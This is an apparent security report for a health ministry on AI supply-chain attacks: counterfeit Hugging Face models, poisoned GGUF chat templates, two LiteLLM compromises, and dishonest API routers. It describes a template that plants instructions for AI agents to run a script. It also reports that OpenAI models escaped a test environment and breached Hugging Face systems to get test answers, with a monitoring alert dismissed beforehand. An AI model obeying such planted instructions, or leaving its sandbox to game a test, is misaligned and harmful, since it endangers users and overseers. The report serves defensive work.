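JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent's first test, 14 seconds after the upload, exposed the secrets of the machine it was running on. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

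### Counterfeit models

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Anyone can put "Llama" or "Qwen" in the model name, so only the account name indicates who published the model.

The largest recent case involved counterfeits of Alibaba's Qwen2. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, in a campaign that began in September 2026. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and relied on users turning on trust_remote_code. The most popular one contained no model, only a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access to the server. After Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within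 days.

Users had downloaded the most popular counterfeit 28,412 times by 28 October, but Pluto Security warned that this was not the number of infected servers. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. That seems low if even a modest share of the downloads had led to lasting infections.

Popularity is poor evidence that a model is genuine. In May 2026, a counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face, with more than 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the publisher copied the original's description almost word for word and added a program that downloaded password-stealing malware onto Windows machines. Obscure models can also be fake. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes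 an earlier counterfeit that contained only a malicious pickle file and had 108 downloads in three days.

### A scan of every public model

On 26 November 2026 a researcher who publishes as Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts. All five were GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 GGUF repositories containing 2.56 petabytes of weights. According to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), the scan also read 572,184 chat templates.

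In the larger campaign, an account called Mir2k uploaded two models advertised as "uncensored" on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part that the usual programs for running GGUF models never read. On 26 November the account replaced both chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. Loading the model did not start the trojan, but running the command would have. The trojan could steal passwords, record keystrokes and give the attacker control of the computer. Hiding a trojan this way would not work with safetensors, because its loader refuses files with extra data.

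The other account, timdedid, published three copies of a small Qwen3 model aimed at people working in security. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the chat template added a hidden instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effect is unknown. Fogel and colleagues had already shown in the laboratory that templates could redirect agents. Düzgün presents these models as the first public evidence of the method in real attacks on Hugging Face.

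The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 of them for Mir2k's. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün's report explains, although its title refers to "2400+ Victims". *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that nobody knows how many computers were infected. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November has the trojan but not the template that asks users to start it.

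The scan found five malicious models among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about one in 45,000. This is a minimum, because the scan ran on a single day and searched only for particular kinds of attack. It would have missed a GGUF model with a backdoor in its weights and a normal template. The count also excludes the 13 repositories in the JFrog case, which Hugging Face had disabled two days before the scan.

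### Flagged models in public code

By January 2026, the Insights DB, a database of scan results from the security company Protect AI, had flagged 16,977 models on Hugging Face. For *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of these models. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in at least one project, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories. Developers had also used flagged models in 1,239 applications on Hugging Face and as the basis for 419 other models.

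This is consistent with Malspark's count of five. The Insights DB flags files that could run code or contain unsafe operations, including many that nobody designed to do harm. Malspark counted only models with evidence of an actual attack, and all five were in a format that doesn't use pickle. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* also notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious.

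Some of the 16,977 models may well be malicious, but the total is not a count of attacks. The most frequently referenced model on Nguyen and colleagues' list is one that Hugging Face made for testing software, and its name appears 976 times, mostly in automated tests. *DITTO* (2026), which presents another scanner, includes models that Hugging Face had marked "Unsafe" among the benign files in its test set.

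A harmless flagged model can still be a problem, because developers who get used to loading unsafe formats may later load a malicious file in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues examined 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files, and extracted recurring patterns in how the code used flagged models. None of these patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. When the code checked a condition before loading, it was usually to select a model or to see whether a copy was already on the machine.

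The researchers then examined five common libraries more closely and found 554 places where the code could load a flagged model unsafely. Of these, 533 involved formats such as pickle. In 272 of those, the developer used a function that had no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer omitted or turned off an available one. In another count, the code turned on trust_remote_code in 48 places.

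These figures probably overstate the danger on a well-maintained machine. Nguyen and colleagues count a PyTorch loading call as unsafe if it omits the weights_only setting, but PyTorch has applied that setting by default since version 2.6. They also read the code without running it, and an organisation might check its models before this code loads them. But they had no access to private code, so the total number of projects that use flagged models is almost certainly higher.

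Unsafe formats can also pass from one model to the next. One flagged text classifier, with more than 655,000 downloads, appeared in 449 GitHub repositories and was the basis for 24 fine-tuned models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied several hubs in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* and, according to Nguyen and colleagues, found that unsafe formats remain common although safer ones exist. The flagged models include medalpaca-7b, a medical language model with 32 fine-tuned variants and the kind of model the health ministry might choose. The flag would be a good reason to look for a safetensors copy from the original publisher, though it would not by itself be evidence of an attack.

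### What file scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans every file with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, each time someone changes a repository. It also lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. It shows scan results from Protect AI and JFrog as well. Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof".

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares several scanners on 84 malicious and 252 benign files. ModelShield, the tool the paper presents, monitors what happens as a model loads. PickleBall allows only the functions that a model's library should need. DynaHug compares a model's requests to the operating system with those of ordinary text-generating models.

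| Scanner | Malicious files flagged or blocked, out of 84 | Benign files wrongly flagged or blocked, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 47 (56%) | 0 |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |
| DynaHug | 84 (100%) | 252 (100%) |

DynaHug flagged every file, so its result is useless in practice. The test put it at a disadvantage, because its developers had trained it only on text-generating models. Another scanner wrongly flagged 16 benign files because it blocks a Python function that harmless models routinely use. ModelShield raised no false alarms, though its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at 95% confidence. It missed 37 malicious files, but at least two of those referred to a file missing from the package, so the attack may have had nothing to run.

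The best tool depends on how many models the user has to check. PickleBall has a one-in-five chance of rejecting a harmless file. That would create too many false alarms for a hub to handle, but a ministry with one model could accept it, particularly if a safetensors copy exists. ModelShield would create less work but let more attacks through.

A label on a hub can also be wrong because no scanner could read the file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), researchers uploaded test files to Hugging Face, which displays the most severe result from its scanners. Harmless models that used a custom-code feature of Keras, another machine-learning library, received the label "Unsafe". Two malicious files in the Skops format received the label "Safe", although none of the scanners could read that format. Hugging Face may have changed this since the test. According to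 Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, a file with no label may be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. *DITTO* measures scanning coverage separately from missed attacks and false alarms, which seems sensible because a scanner that cannot read a file provides no evidence about whether it is safe.

Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to company documentation cited by Cornelißen. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 GB even at four bits per weight, so it would exceed the limit unless the publisher split it into smaller files. Cisco, whose researchers maintain ClamAV, has announced an updated version that also scans for threats specific to AI models. Even so, antivirus engines and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live Mir2k files.

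The counterfeit Qwen2 models got past the scanners for a different reason. Antipov reports that Protect AI's and JFrog's tools checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not identify what the attacker's Python code would do. An engineer who read the script would have been much more likely to notice that it installed a miner and loaded no model.

Düzgün has released a free scanner, gguf-radar, that checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and extra data without running them. It can also rebuild a file without the extra data while keeping the weights unchanged. Cornelißen had not tested it and recommends reading its code before use, since it was only two days old at the time. It has no published false positive rate comparable to those above. Even a 1% rate across the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face would produce about 2,260 false alarms alongside the five malicious models.

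### Attacks outside a hub scan's reach

Removing a model from one hub does not remove copies elsewhere. On 29 November, after Hugging Face had disabled all five models, Cornelißen found one of the timdedid files still available from Ollama, another service for distributing models. Its hash matched that of the malicious file, so Cornelißen could identify it without downloading it. A national team can also use published hashes to search government servers for known malicious files, although this finds only exact copies.

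A scan also shows a repository only as it was when it was scanned. Someone who checked only the chat templates of the Mir2k models on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. Code that downloads another program is even harder to judge, because the attacker can change that program later without changing the files on the hub.

Scans of public hubs don't cover private repositories, models behind an API or files that a contractor delivers directly. They also don't cover break-ins at the hub itself, such as the July 2026 intrusion described in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

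File scanners would also be little help against the criminal group with the stolen hub token. The group could upload backdoored weights in safetensors format to the base model developer's real page. The account name would be genuine, and the package would contain no malicious code.

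## Reported attacks on software dependencies and cloud pipelines

Attackers can use stolen access tokens to tamper with software libraries as well as model pages. In March and October 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, free software that lets an organisation run its own API router. They wanted the passwords and keys on every machine that installed the library. Neither attack altered a model, so scanning model files would not have detected them.

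### Ways into a dependency

Most Python projects download their dependencies from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish a package and installers fetch packages by name. An attacker can publish malware under a name one letter away from a popular package's and wait for users to mistype. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes most malware on the site as new packages, including these lookalikes. The site gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, so its staff rely on outside researchers to help find malicious ones.

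Users can also get the wrong package when they type its name correctly. Many organisations keep private packages on their own servers, and an installer that also searches PyPI may install a public package with the same name instead. In December 2022, an attacker published a package called torchtriton on PyPI, using the name of a package that PyTorch's test releases needed from PyTorch's own server. For about five days, people who installed the Linux test releases got the attacker's version, which copied files from their machines.

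Other attackers take over a genuine project. In 2022 someone took over the ctx package by registering a lapsed domain, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *LiteLLM supply chain attack and securing Python dependencies*. In 2024 attackers targeted Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, by inserting commands into its build system, the automated service that tests software and packages it for release. Users then received a cryptocurrency miner from the project's real page.

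Excessive permissions in a cloud account can make any of these attacks worse. If a program's credentials allow more than its job requires, an intruder who controls that program can use them to reach other machines and data.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM gives software a single interface to models from many companies, so it often holds an organisation's keys to all of them. It had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*.

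A group called TeamPCP reached LiteLLM through other projects. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign through several, including Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system used. On 23 March, a contributor to a public security mailing list warned that the compromise of Trivy seemed to be growing. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, quoted that warning a day later, after the attackers had used Trivy to get into LiteLLM.

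In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer give three causes (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The build system did not specify which version of the Trivy scanner to install. It ran Trivy in the same environment as the steps that publish releases. It also kept long-lived publishing credentials in that environment, where the compromised scanner could read them.

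The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so an auditor who read only that code would have missed the attack. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes malware that collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to a domain resembling LiteLLM's own.

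The malware was discovered because a bug made it keep starting new copies of itself until machines crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. An exchange quoted by Willison (2026) shows that one user investigated with the AI model Claude, which downloaded the package into an isolated container and found the malicious file. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that.

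Accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes and PyPI at 2 hours 32 minutes. NHS England Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, an alert for the English health service, gives 13:38 UTC as the time of the block, almost three hours after the upload. The longer times fit the download figures better. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but at LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would be only 68,000 in 40 minutes. There would normally be about 258,000 in 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI infers that 40% to 50% of installs were set to fetch the latest version instead of a fixed one.

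Because of this difference, a search of old logs that covers only 40 minutes could miss an infection. LiteLLM sensibly told users to check everything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

According to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, was the first to confirm a breach. Mercor told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, but reports that the data included AI companies' training datasets were unconfirmed. *Explained* (Halborn, 2026) claims that outsiders used information from the breach to access Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model, which is also unconfirmed.

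In August the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026). In *Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies*, paddo (2026) explains that CloudSEK worked out these figures from stolen data the attackers had left in public. CloudSEK describes the figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification, so they are not a count of confirmed breaches.

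### LiteLLM in October 2026

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system, adopted short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. These measures did not prevent another compromise, because the next attacker gained control of the release process itself. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives LiteLLM's own account:

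- On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and marked its keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.
- On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The token gave the attacker control of every LiteLLM repository on GitHub.
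- The attacker then collected more tokens, including those of two engineers, and searched mainly for keys to model APIs.
- At about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, LiteLLM's build system published the attacker's version, 1.107.0.
- LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI downloads stopped by 13:23, and LiteLLM removed the infected Docker images by 14:20.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster, so the attacker could start the release with one stolen identity and approve it with another. Keeping the rule might not have helped, because the owner's token could remove it, as Wang points out.

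*LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the official build system built and signed the malicious version, so checking the signature would not have revealed a problem. The official Docker image had been safe in March because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. In October, the label "latest" and two other general labels pointed to infected images, so anyone who downloaded using one of these labels could receive an infected image without choosing version 1.107.0.

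Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they could be used to run. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

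### What one infected library can open

The October malware ran whenever any Python program started on the infected machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. According to Cornelißen, it took cloud credentials, browser passwords, tokens for AI development tools and the model-provider keys in LiteLLM's database. On cloud servers, it also requested the credentials the cloud company issues to the server itself.

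If the health ministry had installed this version on its server, the attacker could have used each stolen credential differently:

| Stolen credential | What the attacker might reach |
|---|---|
| Model API key | Foreign models, run at the ministry's expense |
| Cloud credentials | Clinical notes and fine-tuned weights in storage, to copy or, with write access, to replace |
| Model hub token | Any model that the ministry publishes for other agencies |
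| Build system credentials | The ministry's own software, and every agency that installs it |

The attacker's access would depend on what each credential permitted. The ministry might not know that it had LiteLLM, because other packages, such as frameworks for building AI agents, can install it as a dependency. Nobody could remember all the thousands of packages that Cesarano and Monperrus counted. A ministry needs a stored list of every installed package and version so that it can quickly check whether it is affected when an alert like the NHS's arrives.

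### OpenAI's models inside Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, were responsible. They had left a test environment and were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

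The agents got in by uploading a dataset to Hugging Face, which processes uploaded datasets automatically. The dataset made a processing machine run the agents' code. They then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of linked machines) over a weekend. OpenAI's technical report adds that they ran code on 41 processing machines, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

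Hugging Face also found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It verified that its published packages were clean. A ministry that had downloaded a model that week therefore had no particular reason to discard it. Neither company's account shows whether an attacker with the same access could have altered public models.

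Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its investigators first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial model APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. They instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. A national team that expects to use AI in an investigation could test such a model beforehand.

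OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about earlier activity in the same research environment, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

### Shared clouds and hardware

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one machine, separated by containers. A flaw in that separation can expose every customer on the machine. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed such a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. It could have let a malicious container take control of the host machine. NVIDIA released a fix, but customers of a shared service had to rely on the cloud company to install it.

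Organisations also leave training clusters open to the internet. Ray, a widely used program for spreading AI work across many machines, was designed for trusted networks, and anyone who can reach an unprotected control page can run code on the cluster. The security company Oligo reported attacks on exposed Ray clusters in 2024 and 2025. A ministry can prevent these attacks by putting the control page behind a firewall.

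Some managed cloud services import models from a hub by account and model name. If an owner deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the account name and upload a different model under the same model name. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, demonstrated this in 2025 with abandoned names that were still in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. The services deployed the researchers' models in place of the originals. A service that compared each model's hash with the expected one would have rejected the replacements.

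A ministry that rents its servers can do much less about hardware and firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Researchers at the University of Toronto showed in 2025 that a program could damage another program's model by flipping bits in the memory of the NVIDIA graphics card that both programs were using. One flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Error-correcting memory can repair single flipped bits, so the ministry could ask its cloud company whether it is switched on. The ministry could also pay for a card that no other customer shares.

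### Who attacks, and which attacks stay hidden

Martin reports that Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, but LiteLLM's October attacker remained unidentified. In August 2026, Amazon attributed a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group known as Sapphire Sleet or BlueNoroff, and warned that generative AI was helping the group disguise malware in trusted packages (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). This is one company's attribution, and it does not mean that the same group attacked LiteLLM. It is still a reason for ministries to include state-backed attackers in their threat models, since such attackers may be more willing than criminals to stay hidden for months.

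Case reports cover only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so they cannot show how common such attacks are or how often they succeed. The March malware might have kept stealing credentials for much longer without its bug. OpenAI's models used exposed Hugging Face tokens in May to create a repository there, but OpenAI found and disclosed this only after the larger July intrusion led it to investigate.

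The possible LiteLLM victims named in press reports are mostly large companies, such as Nvidia and Samsung. The lack of small public bodies among them is weak evidence that attackers spared them. A ministry without good logs might never learn that someone had copied its keys, and one that did learn might not disclose it.

### Protections and the cases they fit

Users could have avoided infection in both LiteLLM compromises by pinning the library, which means telling the installer to accept only a chosen version. Other measures would have had to come from LiteLLM or Hugging Face.

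| Protection | Where it would have helped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | LiteLLM's users in March and October; LiteLLM itself, if it had pinned a clean version of Trivy | A version that was already malicious when the team chose it |
| Delayed updates | Both malicious LiteLLM releases, which were public for less than three hours by most accounts | Malware that nobody finds during the delay |
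| Short-lived credentials | The publishing credentials stolen in March; the master key leaked in May and used in October | An attacker who controls the system that issues new credentials |
| Least privilege, meaning only the permissions a job needs | The scanner that could read publishing credentials; the agent tool that held an owner's token; the spread through Hugging Face's clusters | The first break-in |

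For secure pinning, PyPI recommends a lock file that records each package's hash as well as its version number. The installer then rejects a file that someone has replaced under the same version number, which it could not detect from the version number alone. The ministry would have to update the lock file regularly, because old versions accumulate known flaws.

PyPI gives three days as an example of how long to delay updates. A three-day delay would also have protected users of telnyx, a telephony library that TeamPCP compromised on 27 March, because PyPI blocked it after 3 hours 42 minutes. Urgent security fixes need an exception, and some update tools make one by default. The delay works partly because other people install the new version first. If everyone had waited in March, no machines would have crashed, so researchers would have had to find the malware by scanning the package.

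A small ministry can pin versions and delay updates at little expense and without a supplier's help. It can also limit the damage from a malicious library. A server that may contact only approved addresses could not have sent its secrets to the lookalike domains used in March and October. A spending limit on each model API key would reduce the bill if someone stole the key. If a key leaks, the ministry has to delete the file that exposed it and also cancel the key, the step LiteLLM missed in May.

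## Measured and reported risks of model APIs

The ministry can pin the software on its own server, but it cannot pin the API router or the foreign model that handle its hardest questions. These carry five risks: the router can read or change traffic, the seller can deliver a different model from the one the ministry pays for, customer data can leak, outsiders can extract a model or its training data by querying it, and the provider can withdraw access. Researchers have measured router tampering and model substitution directly. Evidence on the other risks comes mostly from single incidents and laboratory attacks.

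### Routers that read or change traffic

A router's operator can read and alter traffic because encryption protects a question on its way to the router and from there to the provider, but not at the router itself. The ministry never sees the provider's original answer.

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined how often operators abuse this position. They bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They also planted credentials for Amazon's cloud and a cryptocurrency key to see whether anyone would use them.

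| What the router did | Routers | Share of 428 |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into responses | 9 (1 paid, 8 free) | 2.1% |
| Accessed the planted Amazon credentials | 17 | 4.0% |
| Misbehaved only under certain conditions, to avoid detection | 2 | 0.5% |
| Took cryptocurrency with the planted key | 1 | 0.2% |

The figure for paid routers is very uncertain. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, finding one bad router would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The counts are also minimums. A router that attacks only after a certain keyword or number of requests can pass a short test, and one that copied the planted credentials without using them would not appear in the table.

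Apparently honest routers can put customers at risk too. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys, which handled 2 billion billed tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already set to act without asking a person for approval. A request may pass through several routers, but the customer configures only the first, as Crosley points out in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*.

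The danger is greatest for agents, because their software carries out tool calls, which are structured instructions such as a command to run. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 malicious examples for *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* and used them to alter the responses that four coding agents received. Without extra protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks. Allowing only listed commands helped, as did having a second language model review each response, but neither stopped every attack.

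A careful attacker can alter a model's response and leave little for a reviewer to notice. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed one field of a response and had the same model rewrite the surrounding explanation to match. On real bug fixes for Django, a web framework, the altered code passed the public tests but failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases.

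The ministry's assistant only writes text, so a malicious router could change a drug dose in its answers but could not run a command on the server. Neither experiment measured how often staff would notice a changed dose.

The ministry could remove the outside operator by running its own router, but it would then have to maintain the software. Crosley counts eleven security advisories for the router LiteLLM, including one for a flaw that let any logged-in user make it send out its provider keys. Attackers also published malicious versions of the package twice in 2026.

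### Paying for one model and receiving another

A seller can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. The customer can't rule this out by reading the model name in the response, because the router can write any name there.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, audited 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They started with 96 questions and chose 25 for each model that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They then put each question to the router and to the official API five times and compared the shares of correct answers. If a router uses the cheaper model for a fraction r of requests, the expected difference is

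D = r × (p_official − p_cheap)

where each p is a model's share of correct answers. A dishonest seller can shrink D by substituting less often or by choosing a substitute that performs almost as well. Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing answers from official and cheaper models, and counted how often their test flagged the mixture:

| Cheaper model used | 10% of answers replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
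|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Astra | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna instead of Astra | 0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

Replacing every Astra answer with one from Luna usually lowered accuracy by no more than 20 percentage points. Replacing a quarter of them would therefore usually lower it by about five points or less, which is hard to detect in 125 answers. The simulation makes substitution easier to detect than it would be in practice, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same cheaper models.

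Some audits identify a model by its fingerprint, a characteristic pattern in its answers. Wu and colleagues cite a method called GhostPrint that fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A seller can also use a router that detects test questions and sends them to the real model, and sends everything else to the cheap one. Auditors can make this harder by keeping their questions secret and spreading them among ordinary requests. Other audits statistically compare the answers with those of a reference model on the auditor's own machine, which isn't possible if the provider keeps the weights private. Methods that verify the computation itself generally need the seller's cooperation or special hardware.

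In the first round, the test flagged seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. The largest gap was on Opus, where one cheap router answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API. The gap was almost the same when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Routers that pass once still need retesting, because another router, which charged the official price, passed with Astra in the first round and fell almost 25 percentage points behind in the second.

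A flag doesn't prove substitution, because changed instructions, different settings or stored answers can also lower accuracy. The audit also requires access to the official API. Some customers use routers because the official service is unavailable in their country, so they have nothing to compare the router's answers with. A national team in that position could ask a foreign partner to collect the official answers.

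Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 responses to requests for code and set-up instructions. If the sample were random, the rate of such additions would be below about 0.09% at 95% confidence. This finding is compatible with Liu and colleagues' results, because the two studies chose routers differently and Wu and colleagues sent simple requests that contained no credentials to steal. Four routers returned tool calls that the request had explicitly forbidden, but none did so in the second round.

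Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For a 500-token question, even the smallest surplus would make the reported input 9.4 times as long. The researchers could check account balances at six routers, and one charged for the extra tokens. They could not tell whether this router had added hidden text to the requests or reported a false number.

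### Signed responses and attested routers

Luo and colleagues propose that the provider digitally sign the tool calls in each response. Before the agent acts, a small program on the customer's machine checks the signature and rejects any response whose signature is missing or wrong. The provider signs a standardised version of each tool call because honest routers often change a message's format. If the provider signed the whole message instead, the program would also reject responses with these harmless changes.

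In tests on a widely used router, the program rejected every altered response and no unaltered ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or less than two milliseconds for a ten-second answer. The program works only if the provider signs, and Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues found no major provider doing so. The signature also covers only tool calls, so it would not reveal a changed dose in an ordinary sentence. The ministry would need a signature that covers the answer's text and, to detect substitution, the name of the model.

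A router can instead run in attested hardware, which needs no help from the provider. In the design that Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, tested, the part of the router that handles the text runs in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or change. It works as follows:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the code in the enclave and signs it.
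2. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version that someone has inspected.
3. Only if both are correct does the customer's software send the question, encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The enclave passes the question to one of the providers listed in its code and returns the answer unchanged.

This adds about six milliseconds to each request. The customer no longer has to trust the router's operator with the text, but must trust the hardware maker and whoever inspected the code. The part that handles the text has only 851 lines, so an inspection is feasible. When Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in that code, one AI coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

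The design does not protect against physical attacks on the processor or against side channels, which can leak secrets through signals such as timing. The operator still sees the length and timing of each message and chooses which provider account to use. An operator who profits from reading traffic or substituting models has no reason to adopt the design. A government could require it in a contract, which seems more realistic for a small state than persuading a foreign provider to sign its responses.

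### Leaks of customer data

Even an honest router passes the ministry's questions to the provider, which may store them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), for example, explains that the company keeps data from customers' use of its Fable 5 model for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Keeping this data may make misuse easier to catch, but it also leaves more for an intruder to steal.

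Customer data held by API providers and their suppliers has leaked. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to the internet without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and API keys. Later that year, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had copied the names and email addresses of some API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The attacker did not get any prompts or API keys, but the case shows that a provider's suppliers may also hold customer data.

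No outside test can show that a router or provider deletes what it promises to delete. Wu and colleagues note that a router can store conversations while returning correct answers. The ministry can reduce the harm by removing patients' names and other identifying details before a question leaves its server, although an unusual combination of symptoms may still identify someone in a small country.

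### Extracting a model or its training data

Outsiders can learn more from a model's answers than its owner intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. A language model's last step turns an internal list of d numbers, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W × h

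The vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, but each list of scores z depends on only d numbers. An attacker who collects enough of these lists can find d by counting the independent patterns among them, and can use those patterns to recover W, the weights of the last layer, up to a change of coordinates. The attack recovers only that layer, and it needs an API that gives detailed information about token scores. OpenAI and Google restricted their APIs in response. Distillation is an easier way to copy most of what a model can do, since it needs only the model's answers.

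Model APIs can also leak training data. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced exact passages from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 such passages with $200 worth of queries.

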